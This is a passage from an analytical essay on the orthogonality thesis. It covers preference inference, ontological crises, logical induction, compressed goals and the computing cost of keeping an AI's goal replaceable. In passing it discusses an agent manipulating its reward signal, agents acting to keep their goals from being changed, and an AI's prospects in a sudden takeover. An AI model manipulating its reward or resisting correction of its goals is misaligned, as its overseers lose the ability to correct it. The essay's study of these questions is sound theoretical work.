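Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a harder case, in which the agent may also be bad at getting what it wants. They want to know whether an AI could work out people's preferences by watching them. They describe a person as a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and the planner turns the scores into a policy, π, which is the person's complete behaviour:

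p(R) = π

All of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness goes into p. The observer's task is to recover p and R from π.

In their setting, a person's behaviour is a policy, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation and exactly how the environment responds. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy, some planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. An AI that can't rule out any reward function can't be sure of serving the person well, because whatever it does, its loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

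One would expect simplicity to solve this problem, as it does when scientists choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't remove some absurd answers. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when it looks like rain because she wants to stay dry. At least four other accounts fit everything she does:

- She wants nothing, and her planner runs through a fixed routine.
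- She wants, at every moment, to do precisely what she is about to do, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates doing precisely what she is about to do, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- She wants to get wet, and her planner is as bad at getting her wet as the sensible account says it is good at keeping her dry.

The first three are about as simple as any account can be. Whatever pair (p, R) is correct, a short program can apply p to R to get the policy π, and another short program can turn π into any of the three. If these conversions never add more than c bits, then

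K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every pair that fits the behaviour, including the simplest. The fourth account just puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so it is about as complex as the sensible one.

The result assumes a programming language in which c is small. This rules out contrived languages, such as one that writes the sensible account as the single digit 0 and makes every other account very long. Adding running time to the measure doesn't help, because a planner that follows a fixed routine takes no longer to run than the behaviour itself. People have also suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the first three accounts, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

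For the strong form, the result means that someone has to define the optimizer and the goal before adding their lengths. The earlier paperclip agent had a shortest program of 10,070 bits. Ignoring small constants, one can divide it in at least three ways:

| Account of the agent | Optimizer | Goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general planner that wants paperclips | 10,000 | 600 | 10,600 |
| A fixed routine that wants nothing | 10,070 | 0 | 10,070 |
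| A trivial planner that wants to do whatever it does | 0 | 10,070 | 10,070 |

The absurd accounts satisfy the equality reading exactly, while the sensible one is off by 530 bits, the amount of information the planner and the goal share. Every agent has absurd accounts like these, so the equation is always true under some division into planner and goal. It is informative only if something other than behaviour and simplicity determines the division.

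### Could the sensible account still be the simplest?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd accounts are simple, but they only conjecture, for informal reasons, that the sensible account is more complicated. A sensible account has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account has to include such differences and also class them as mistakes, though judgments of what counts as a mistake may vary between cultures, or in the same person from day to day. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors and have not found one.

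One critic replies that these reasons show that the sensible account is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. That program might be the sensible planner applied to the sensible reward. If so, the absurd accounts would contain the sensible one, since they also have to generate the behaviour, and a search that tried programs in order of length would find the sensible account first. The critic adds that the original argument would also undermine physics. One could describe the universe as an empty void plus a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, but physicists don't worry that preferring simple theories will lead them to this one.

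Armstrong answers that the sensible account contains information the behaviour lacks about how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. The absurd accounts imply either that every choice is perfect or that every choice is equally bad. Unless a short program can calculate the real shortfalls from the behaviour, the sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones. This is correct, but if the critic is right that the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the planner and the reward, then such a program exists. So they disagree about whether the shortest program that behaves like a human contains a planner and a reward, and no one has found that program.

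The account with two minus signs is a problem even if the critic is right. If the signs add ten bits, the coin-toss distribution makes this account about a thousandth as likely as the sensible one, but changing the programming language can easily shift the difference by ten bits.

### Defining a goal by its length

Some researchers have tried to use description length to define when a system has a goal. One proposal starts from two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, the first by searching through possible games and the second by looking up its moves in a table. They behave identically until someone changes the winning rule, and then only the first adapts.

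According to this proposal, a goal is a description of behaviour that stays short as the environment grows. A table that assigns an arbitrary one of four directions to each square of a maze needs two bits per square, so it takes 20,000 bits for a maze of 100 by 100 squares and two million for one of 1,000 by 1,000. If the map isn't counted as part of the description, "head for the exit" takes the same number of bits for both. But a short description isn't enough to show that a machine has a goal, because a machine that always turns left also has one. The proposal's author agrees that this machine isn't pursuing a goal, since it does nothing to make sure it can keep turning left.

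A second proposal compares the cost of the behaviour with the cost of the goal. It uses a cost C that adds the length of a program to a charge for computing time and memory. A policy π has "goal-directed intelligence" of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of starting beliefs such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D + g

Here D is the number of bits needed to specify the beliefs. If the utility function takes 100 bits to specify, the beliefs take 400, and the simplest equally successful policy takes 10,000, then g is 9,500. The agent is doing something hard to reach a goal that can be stated briefly.

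This definition rules out the absurd accounts. If the goal is "do whatever this policy does", the utility function takes about as long to describe as the policy, so g is close to zero. If the agent wants nothing, every policy is equally successful, including trivial ones, so g can't be large. The accounts with a perverse planner don't qualify either, because the definition considers only goals that the agent is good at achieving. That restriction is an assumption about the agent, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must add.

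The penalty for computation matters because K ignores running time. One commenter gave made-up figures in which a program that recognizes checkmate takes 100 bytes, a program that trains a chess network takes 50,000, and the trained network takes a billion. K of the network is at most about 50,000 bytes, because the training program can regenerate it. The second proposal's author first thought the definition would fail without a penalty for computation, but later argued that a version using K alone also works if the beliefs come from an ideal prior that no computer can calculate. The author also hoped to show that a sufficiently intelligent policy has an essentially unique goal, but now thinks the original formal statement of this is false.

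*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses prediction instead of length. It counts a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the system optimizes that function helps predict its behaviour. This gives a usable score for a particular goal, but a contrived goal that refers directly to the system's own actions would predict them perfectly, so the result depends on which goals the researcher is willing to consider.

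In a later essay, *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong distinguishes two reasons for describing something in terms of what it wants. The first is to predict what it will do, which is the purpose of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" of treating a thing as a rational agent. The second, which is Armstrong's, is to learn people's preferences so that they can be satisfied. A description that is good for one purpose may be useless for the other. For example, the fixed-routine account of the woman with the umbrella predicts her behavior perfectly but doesn't help someone choose a present for her.

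### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his manner, that he has the winning cards. These goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same move. An observer who can also examine the agent's workings has more evidence.

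Alice could be running either of two programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Someone who reads the code can tell which program she is running, as long as the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain or a neural network, so an observer has to work out what each part represents. A later section covers attempts to do this in language models.

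An agent may also have no separate beliefs and goals to label. One commenter suggests that an onlooker might calculate an agent's preferences from many parts of the agent, even though the agent never calculates them itself. For example, a common type of learning system stores a single number for each action, its estimate of the total future reward, and picks the action with the highest number. In the umbrella example, it would store 5 for taking the umbrella and 4.5 for leaving it. The 5 could come from a 25% chance of 8 and a 75% chance of 4, or from even chances of 8 and 2, and the system needn't represent either combination. A designer who wanted to change the system's goal without changing its beliefs would have no separate number for the goal to edit.

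Taylor suspects that the parts of the human brain that seem to contain values similarly mix built-in preferences with what the person has learned. She adds that people acquire many of the values they act on through language, which also carries facts and arguments. Peter Singer's writing, for example, has changed what some readers do as well as what they say. People can switch between calling themselves basically selfish and basically altruistic without changing their behaviour much. Their behaviour rarely shows which description is right, because most of it would serve either goal. Taylor concludes that if the orthogonality thesis is true, humans may have no identifiable values of the kind it describes.

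These are everyday observations, not measurements of brains, and others suggest that beliefs and wants can be separate. Getting hungry, for example, changes what someone wants from the kitchen without changing where they think the food is. Human brains therefore seem to keep some wants and beliefs apart while blending others. Taylor accepts that a superintelligence might divide cleanly into beliefs and goals, and nothing about human brains prevents engineers from designing one that does. Her evidence is stronger against the assumption that intelligence tends to divide this way however it is produced. Human intelligence is the most capable general intelligence that anyone has studied closely, and evolution produced it without a neat division. Training a neural network doesn't require one either.

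## Goals when the agent's picture of the world changes

Even an agent with a separate utility function has to define it in terms of an ontology, the set of objects and properties that the agent uses to describe the world. The goal "more paperclips" makes sense only if the ontology includes paperclips. As the agent learns, it may replace its ontology with a more accurate one. Taylor argues that intelligence can influence goals through such changes.

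Suppose an agent knows only classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It works out the temperature from the movement of atoms, which it treats as small objects with definite positions and speeds. Then it learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. If its utility function takes a list of atoms as input, the new model may not provide that list. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses this example to introduce what he calls an ontological crisis. The agent can't plan until it decides how its old goal applies to its new model.

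AIXI avoids the problem because its goal refers only to its reward signal, and its inputs keep the same form whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the agent may manipulate the signal instead of changing the world as its designers intended.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposes a map φ from the new model back to the old one. For each new state s, φ(t | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state t. The agent can then give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

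U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

He tries this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U_old is 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The method finds φ as follows:

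1. Write down, for each model, where each step leads from each square and what the agent sees there.
2. Choose a trial map from the new squares to the old ones, and a second map in the other direction.
3. Translate a new square into the old model, predict the result of a step, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same starting from the old squares.
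4. Compare what the two models predict the agent will see.
5. Adjust both maps until the total mismatch is as small as possible.

The best of ten runs produced this map, with small probabilities rounded away:

| New square | Matching old square | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. A goal of standing on the second square would be harder to translate. The same map gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square a utility of about 0.5. But the agent might have wanted to be one step from the left end, or a third of the way along. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the old goal doesn't determine which one the agent should aim for in the new corridor.

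The two models also don't match perfectly. In the new model, a step right from the middle square always leads to the fourth square. If we use de Blanc's maps to translate the middle square into the old model, take the step there and translate back, there is only a 36% chance of the fourth square and a 50% chance of the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

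### Why Taylor finds such mappings unsatisfactory

Translation would be easy if the new ontology only added detail to the old one, because a map between them could then preserve the old structure (mathematicians call such a map a homomorphism). Taylor points out that physics hasn't developed like this. Relativity contradicts Newtonian mechanics about such basic matters as whether two distant events happen at the same time, so anyone translating between them has to distort something. She compares this to matching a plan of a house to the real building when the building has more rooms, connected differently.

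De Blanc's method has the agent measure the distortion and keep it as small as possible. Taylor asks why the agent should trust any particular measure of distortion. Choosing one seems to her more like having a preference than solving a problem by reasoning.

She concludes that goals and intelligence are correlated, because more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic ontologies and agents most naturally state their goals in the ontology they have. She suggests that paperclips are most relevant to agents of around human intelligence, and that caring about them becomes increasingly unnatural above that level.

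Gillis (2016) made a bolder argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. He thinks people survive big changes of worldview because they hold their values loosely and can look at a problem from many perspectives, which influence each other. If that is the only way to survive such changes, any mind capable of pioneering science must let its values drift. An AI that kept pursuing paperclips would therefore be too rigid to make the discoveries that would make it dangerous. This would refute even the weak form, because a fixed goal would limit the agent's intelligence. But Gillis gives no reason why other minds must cope as people do.

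An agent that expects to make fewer paperclips if it changes its goal has a reason to translate that goal faithfully, just as Gandhi had a reason to refuse the pill. This is a good reply when one translation is clearly the most faithful, but it doesn't help the agent that wanted to stand on the second square. That agent has two equally faithful translations and no reason to prefer either.

The agent may also have less to translate than Taylor suggests. People who learn quantum mechanics can still find the paperclips on their desks, because "paperclip" remains a useful concept for predicting what happens there. If an advanced agent did stop using the concept, its designers could include the old ontology and a translation rule in the goal's description. That description would take more bits, but the agent would need no more than the optimizer and this longer goal, so the upper-bound reading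 of the strong form could still hold. Goals that need such additions would still be less likely than goals that already fit the new ontology.

Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in humans, raises the possibility that any agent could use the same general algorithm to move from one ontology to another. He considers Taylor's failure to find a satisfactory solution very weak evidence that none exists, and Taylor has said she would change her mind if someone found one. Dai is right that a few unsuccessful attempts don't show that a problem is insoluble. But the corridor example suggests that some goals don't contain enough information to determine their own translation, so a general algorithm would have to get the missing information from somewhere else.

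None of this counts much against the weak form. One commenter argues that an arbitrarily intelligent agent could still arrive, by some path of learning, at any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality. A designer who already had an accurate ontology could write the goal in its terms from the start. The exceptions would be goals about things that don't exist, such as souls if there are none, but the thesis arguably already excludes these as intractable, because nobody could work out how to advance them.

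### The diagonality and obliqueness theses

Taylor contrasts the orthogonality thesis with an idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who describes a "diagonal" between intelligence and goals. She found no precise statement of it in his work, so she wrote her own. Her diagonality thesis is that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. If this is true, sufficiently intelligent agents will end up wanting nearly the same thing, whatever goals they started with.

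Her own view, the obliqueness thesis, is that diagonality and the strong form of orthogonality are both false. She thinks agents' values change as they become more intelligent, but don't all converge on the same values. She adds that agents don't tend to divide into a belief-like part that converges and a value-like part that stays fixed, because some of their parts do neither.

Taylor rejects diagonality partly because something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent to her. That is close to accepting the weak form, although she thinks some of her arguments cast doubt on the weak form too. She disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about the strong form and about which goals advanced agents are likely to have.

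### Capable agents have more coherent preferences

One of Taylor's arguments starts from expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. No agent can do this perfectly in a complicated world, because the calculations are too long. Unintelligent agents fall far short, and more intelligent ones should come closer, since an agent with circular preferences can lose money repeatedly through trades it prefers. Taylor concludes that intelligence and preferences are not independent, because low intelligence combines awkwardly with coherent preferences, and high intelligence with incoherent ones.

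This is correct, but coherence limits the form of an agent's preferences and not their content. Suppose an agent has to choose between each pair of ten outcomes. There are 45 pairs, and so 2^45, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of choice. Only 3,628,800 of these, about one in ten million, rank the outcomes consistently. But each outcome comes first in exactly a tenth of the consistent rankings, so coherence alone gives a forecaster no reason to expect one favourite over another.

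The argument counts against a strong form that covers every pattern of preference at every level of intelligence. Yudkowsky's version is unaffected because it covers only tractable goals, and an agent with circular preferences has no stable goal to advance. Taylor thinks the argument also casts doubt on the weak form, but the weak form needs the same restriction and, with it, is also unaffected.

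The freedom to choose a utility function doesn't establish orthogonality either. One of Taylor's readers points out that coherence is a minimal requirement, and showing that agents must meet it doesn't rule out others. Taylor agrees, and thinks this freedom is evidence only against diagonality.

### How logical induction works

No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so Taylor wants a theory of agents that are still thinking. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it requires a reasoner to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of the premises that imply it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation.

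Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer an alternative based on a market. Taylor is one of the five authors. The market works as follows:

1. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's probability, so a price of 30 cents means 30%.
2. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.
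3. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, see the day's prices and decide what to buy and sell.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. "Possible" here means consistent with what the theorem prover has established so far.

A logical inductor is a series of daily prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can generate these prices. If the digits of π follow no pattern that a fast program can find, the inductor learns to give each distant digit a 10% chance of being a 7 until it has time to calculate that digit.

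*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches the proof that every price eventually settles. If a price swung between, say, 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying low and selling high.

Some sentences are undecidable: the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms has such sentences if it covers basic arithmetic and a computer can list the axioms. The price of an undecidable sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price fell all the way to zero, this trader would own an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar. Each share might still be worth $1, since nothing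 ever refutes the sentence, so the trader would exploit the market.

Designers have some choice about where these prices settle. Universal inductors are a simple version that assigns probabilities to strings of bits. For any finite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, a designer can pick positive fractions that add up to 1, then add a trader with a much larger budget than the rest. This trader buys each possibility below its chosen price and sells it above, so the prices settle at exactly the chosen values. *what are universal inductors again* explains how to turn a universal inductor into an inductor for any mathematical theory by matching bits to sentences and conditioning on the theorems. The choice is limited, though, because there are only countably many inductors, too few to cover every way of assigning final probabilities, as a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*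 notes.

### What logical induction implies about goals

Two ideal reasoners can thus disagree forever about an undecidable sentence, which Taylor takes as evidence against diagonality. She also thinks logical induction counts against orthogonality. It is hard to know in advance which sentences are undecidable, and even the probabilities assigned to undecidable ones change as the inductor makes them consistent with each other. She therefore finds no part of the inductor that stays fixed while it reasons, which a set of values would have to do.

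Taylor connects this with goals by imagining that symbols for utility are added to the inductor's language. Suppose one new sentence says that outcome X has the higher utility, another says that Y does, and an axiom says that exactly one of them is true. If the prices are 70 and 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and will owe only $1, whichever sentence is true. The trader gains 30 cents even if nobody can ever find out which one is true. A trader could do this every day, so the inductor has to learn to make the prices add up to $1. They might settle at 70 and 30 cents, or at 40 and 60. In the second case, the agent has switched from favouring X to favouring Y by becoming more consistent, without discovering any fact about X or Y.

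The agent would probably not resist such a change. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs, and that it doesn't expect them, on average, to move in either direction. An agent that treated its utilities as open mathematical questions would therefore regard the revised answers as better. It would have no reason to protect its current answers the way Gandhi protects his wish not to kill.

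But the designer of a paperclip maximizer could define utility as the number of paperclips instead of leaving it open. Thinking more would then improve the agent's estimates of that number without changing the goal. Taylor could answer that the agent still has to decide what counts as a paperclip, but that is the problem of translating between ontologies again.

A designer who did add new utility symbols could also fix their prices with the large-budget trader. The designer can easily tell that no axiom settles the value of a symbol they have just invented, whereas it may be hard to tell whether an ordinary mathematical conjecture is undecidable. This seems to provide the kind of fixed, value-like part that Taylor doubts, at least for a finite list of outcomes.

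Logical induction is also a poor guide to what an agent will believe by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone ruins its beliefs on any finite number of days, for instance by setting every price to zero on day 23. The theory therefore guarantees good beliefs only in the long run. The researchers also say that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. Logical induction shows that an ideal reasoner's values could change obliquely, but it gives little reason to expect that of the systems companies will build.

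Taylor's case would be weaker if a fixed set of starting probabilities could do everything a logical inductor does, because designers could then specify the free part in advance. She reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to find such a set and failed. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* discusses several candidates, two of which rely on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. A real computer can only approximate these two. As with ontologies, the lack of a solution so far is weak evidence that none exists.

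One reader argues that Yudkowsky's tractability clause already covers undecidable questions, because if the best way to achieve a goal depends on such a question, the difficulty is part of the goal itself. This defends the strong form well, since a superintelligence working for paperclip-loving aliens would face the same question as an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake. The reader adds that people routinely act on unproved mathematical claims, using whatever evidence they have. However, agents with the same utility function could still answer the question differently and so behave differently. Taylor therefore thinks that designers would have to align an AI's beliefs about such questions with human judgment, as well as its goal.

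### Symmetries that change values

People who think hard about ethics often notice that two things they had valued differently are alike in every way that seems to matter. For example, someone might believe that staying the same person depends on keeping the same atoms. They might then learn that physics treats any two carbon atoms in the same state as interchangeable, and stop caring which ones they are made of. Taylor says these symmetry arguments are more popular among people who have thought more about the issues. She expects a superintelligence to notice further symmetries and adjust its values to fit, and she finds it hard to describe such adjustments as new information applied to an unchanging utility function.

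This is good evidence that human values change with reflection. But reflection may not cause all of the difference Taylor describes, since people who already like tidy principles may be more likely to study ethics. An agent can also notice a symmetry without caring about it. Parfit's man knows that Tuesdays are much like other days but is still indifferent to his pain on future Tuesdays. Similarly, if an agent's utility function counts paperclips made on Tuesdays twice, the agent can understand that the day makes no physical difference and still wait until Tuesday to make them.

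This argument therefore doesn't refute the weak form. A defender of the strong form need only say that the rule about Tuesdays is part of the goal, and that the extra bits it takes belong to the goal's description. But symmetrical goals are often shorter to describe, so they may be more likely, especially in agents that, like people, revise their values whenever they find an arbitrary distinction in them.

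### Ngo on compressed goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that as AIs become more intelligent, they will represent the world in increasingly compressed ways, much as a few physical laws can replace a long list of observations. If their goals are compressed in the same way, those goals will become simpler. He thinks the simplest goals resemble filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern, which people in this debate call squiggles. He therefore predicts that very intelligent AIs will tend towards such goals, unless the trend breaks down at high levels of intelligence.

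Ngo assumes that the pressure towards simplicity applies almost equally to goals and other concepts because, he argues, beliefs and goals don't separate cleanly. In people, having a goal often seems roughly the same as deeply believing that achieving it would be good. He also notices that his mind tries to simplify his moral goals much as it simplifies his beliefs.

One critic replies that a new ontology gives the agent a new way to express its goal without making the goal simpler. He adds that growing wiser has given him a richer sense of what he cares about than he had as a child. Another critic points out that intelligent agents also represent things that simpler ones can't. A mathematician may have a more compact understanding of calculus than a student, but also wants to prove theorems that the student can't understand. Dogs seem to have more complicated goals than single-celled organisms,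 and people more complicated goals than dogs.

Ngo's argument works only if compression discards part of the goal, such as an exception or a second thing the agent cared about. A shorter description of the same goal would leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. An agent that could foresee that it would lose part of its goal would have a reason to prevent this. Compression may also discard little if the goal is already a short pointer to a concept the agent uses for other purposes.

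However, if some blind pressure did simplify beliefs and goals alike, goals might be more vulnerable. An agent that oversimplifies its beliefs will make bad predictions, which give it a reason to restore the missing detail, but an agent that has lost part of a goal may never notice. During training, low reward could restore the missing part, but only if the simpler goal led to worse behaviour in the situations that training covered.

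Ngo presents his argument as a claim about which goals are likely. He says it is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which he takes to be about which agents are possible. He considers it extreme to claim that goals and beliefs are uncorrelated. If they were, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human to have goals involving souls or phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. He is right that this is implausible, but it shows only that intelligence makes some goals less likely, not that the remaining goals converge on squiggles.

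### Three degrees or sixty

Taylor's intuitive guess is that the angle between intelligence and values is 3 degrees, which would make them almost diagonal. She doesn't claim to know how strongly intelligence affects values, and she says it is unclear what question her guess answers. The commenter who defends the weak form suspects the angle is more like 60 degrees.

Statisticians can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle. An angle of 3 degrees corresponds to a correlation of about 0.999, and 60 degrees to 0.5. Neither Taylor nor the commenter proposes this measure. To use it, someone would have to assign a number to each agent's goals and choose a population of agents to measure the correlation across.

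## The computing cost of keeping the goal replaceable

The strong form is a claim about efficiency, so it could fail even for an agent whose goal is stable and clearly separate from its beliefs. Keeping the two separate may take computing power that a rival could use for something else. We can't settle this by looking at the unbounded agents described earlier, because they never run short of computing power.

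### How much a small gap would matter

On Arbital, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether an AI with human values would lose anything important if it met his 95% efficiency standard. Yudkowsky thought it would be at no disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies or in a sudden takeover, and at little disadvantage if AI developed slowly.

Christiano answered with the toy race from the first section, in which luck typically doubles or halves a project's productivity. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve and one project is only e times as efficient as the other, the less efficient project's chance of winning is

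P(win) = Φ( ln e / (√2 · ln 2) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The √2 is there because luck affects both projects. Christiano gives only the result for a 5% handicap, but the same formula shows how quickly larger gaps become decisive:

| Relative efficiency | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 95% | 48% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001% | practically zero |

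The handicap also matters more when luck averages out. In a race of 100 rounds with independent luck, a project with 95% efficiency would win about 30% of the time. More competitors would also lower its chances. Christiano guesses that the overall loss from a 5% gap is tenths of a percent, and that even slight coordination between projects could avoid it. For a forecaster, the difference between 95% and 99% efficiency therefore matters little compared with the difference between 95% and 10%.

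### Why some goals might cost more to pursue

One of Christiano's doubts is about goals that refer to the outside world. Many useful learning algorithms work by increasing a signal that the system can sense, such as a reward. An agent that cares about diamonds, or about people, would have to adapt these algorithms to pursue something it can't sense directly. He thinks this might take a constant fraction of the agent's resources, however large the agent became. A constant loss of 3% would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's stricter one, which requires the loss to shrink towards zero.

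Arbital's entry reports a more serious version of this worry. An AI that retrains its own parts has to check that they still serve its goal, and it may be able to do this adequately only for goals defined directly by its sense data. Christiano doesn't consider this the most likely outcome but gives it significant probability. In that case, agents that pursue paperclips and agents that pursue human welfare would be at the same disadvantage to agents that care only about their own inputs, because both goals concern the outside world.

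He also doubts that an agent's final goal can stay separate from its everyday operations. A large agent would have many parts, perhaps one that plans routes and another that negotiates prices. The literal form of orthogonality seems to require that most of these parts work the same way whatever the final goal is. But it may be impossible to direct such generic behaviour at an arbitrary goal unless the behaviour already reflects that goal.

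Christiano imagines a system that devotes one part in a billion of its storage to the content of its goal. If the goal takes 100 bits to describe, the system has room for one copy in every 100 billion bits, or about 12 gigabytes. If it takes 10,000 bits, the system has room for one copy in every 1,250 gigabytes. Within that limit, smaller parts can't each hold the whole goal. An agent with a more complicated goal must either let larger parts work without a copy of the goal or use more storage for copies.

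A short pointer to the goal would help, such as Christiano's example of a goal to do whatever is written in a certain envelope. He points out that even this pointer may be longer than the simplest goals, but in the earlier examples such differences came to tens of bits, which adds little unless a very large number of parts need the goal.

A defender could also say that most parts need only a subgoal, just as a driver can deliver steel without knowing what the factory makes. But the driver would need to know more if the lorry broke down and only half the load could be sent on. The efficiency loss therefore depends on how often small parts have to make choices that their instructions don't cover, which neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has estimated.

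Christiano puts less weight on these scenarios than on how little anyone knows about such systems, which he considers reason enough to reject Yudkowsky's 99% confidence. (The next section covers another of his scenarios, in which processes inside an agent spread for their own sake.)

### Searching at every step or training once

Existing AI systems offer some evidence about how much extra computing it takes to keep an AI's goal separate. One AI researcher distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means engineers can build an AI for any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means a finished AI can switch between arbitrary goals as it runs.

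A planning program can have runtime orthogonality. It consists of a world model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that scores those results, and a planner that looks for the best-scoring plan. If someone replaces the reward function, the next plan will serve the new goal. But the program has to search before every action. With 5 possible actions and a plan 10 steps long, there are 5^10, or almost 10 million, plans to check. With better search methods, the program checks fewer plans but still has to search each time.

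A trained policy chooses good actions without searching through plans. Most of the computing happens once, in advance, when training adjusts the parameters of a neural network. Suppose training takes as much computation as checking 10 trillion plans, and using the network afterwards takes almost none. After about a million actions, the network will have used less computation in total than the exhaustive planner. But its goal is built into the same parameters as its skills, so a network trained to win a game may be useless if the goal changes to losing it.

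The researcher argues that full flexibility takes more computing resources for other reasons too. A system that must be ready for any goal has to store information that its present goal doesn't need, and it can't use shortcuts that work for only one task. Humans and neural networks both seem to fall somewhere between full flexibility and full specialization. How quickly the computing resources needed grow with flexibility could determine whether the future contains a few general AIs or a huge number of specialized ones.

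Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis was only about design. The researcher had explained the distinction between design and runtime in a footnote, but agreed that it belonged in the main text and suggested "well-factoredness" as a better name for the runtime property.

The readers are right, and their objection protects the strong form as well as the weak one. The strong form compares a paperclip maximizer with equally capable agents that have other goals, and all of these agents can have their goals built in. If training a network to make paperclips takes about as much computation as training it for another equally tractable goal, neither goal has an advantage. The goal can be replaceable in the training program instead of in the agent. A program that contains the training procedure, environment and goal can produce the finished agent, so an upper bound on its description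 length like the earlier one still holds.

However, this defence assumes that training works about equally well for every goal. Developers can reward only what they can measure, so some goals are much easier to train than others. Being able to replace the goal at runtime also matters to anyone who discovers after training that an AI has the wrong goal, because a trained policy may have no separate goal to replace.

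### Successor features

Some algorithms do most of their computing before they know the goal but can still change goals quickly. One approach uses successor features, which appear in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A designer chooses features of the world, φ(s), that might matter in a state s, and describes a goal by giving each feature a weight:

r(s) = φ(s) · w

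The reward r is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. For each action a, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in the future:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + … ]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow the action, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later states less weight. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total expected reward is the same weighted sum of the expected features:

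Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

Q is the value of taking action a in state s. For example, a cleaning robot has learned how much dust it would collect and how much noise it would make after going to the kitchen or the hall. Its owner first gives dust a weight of 1 and noise a weight of −0.2, then changes the weight of noise to −1:

| Action | Dust | Noise | Value at first | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
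| Kitchen | 9 | 10 | 7 | −1 |
| Hall | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 2 |

The robot switches from the kitchen to the hall without learning anything new.

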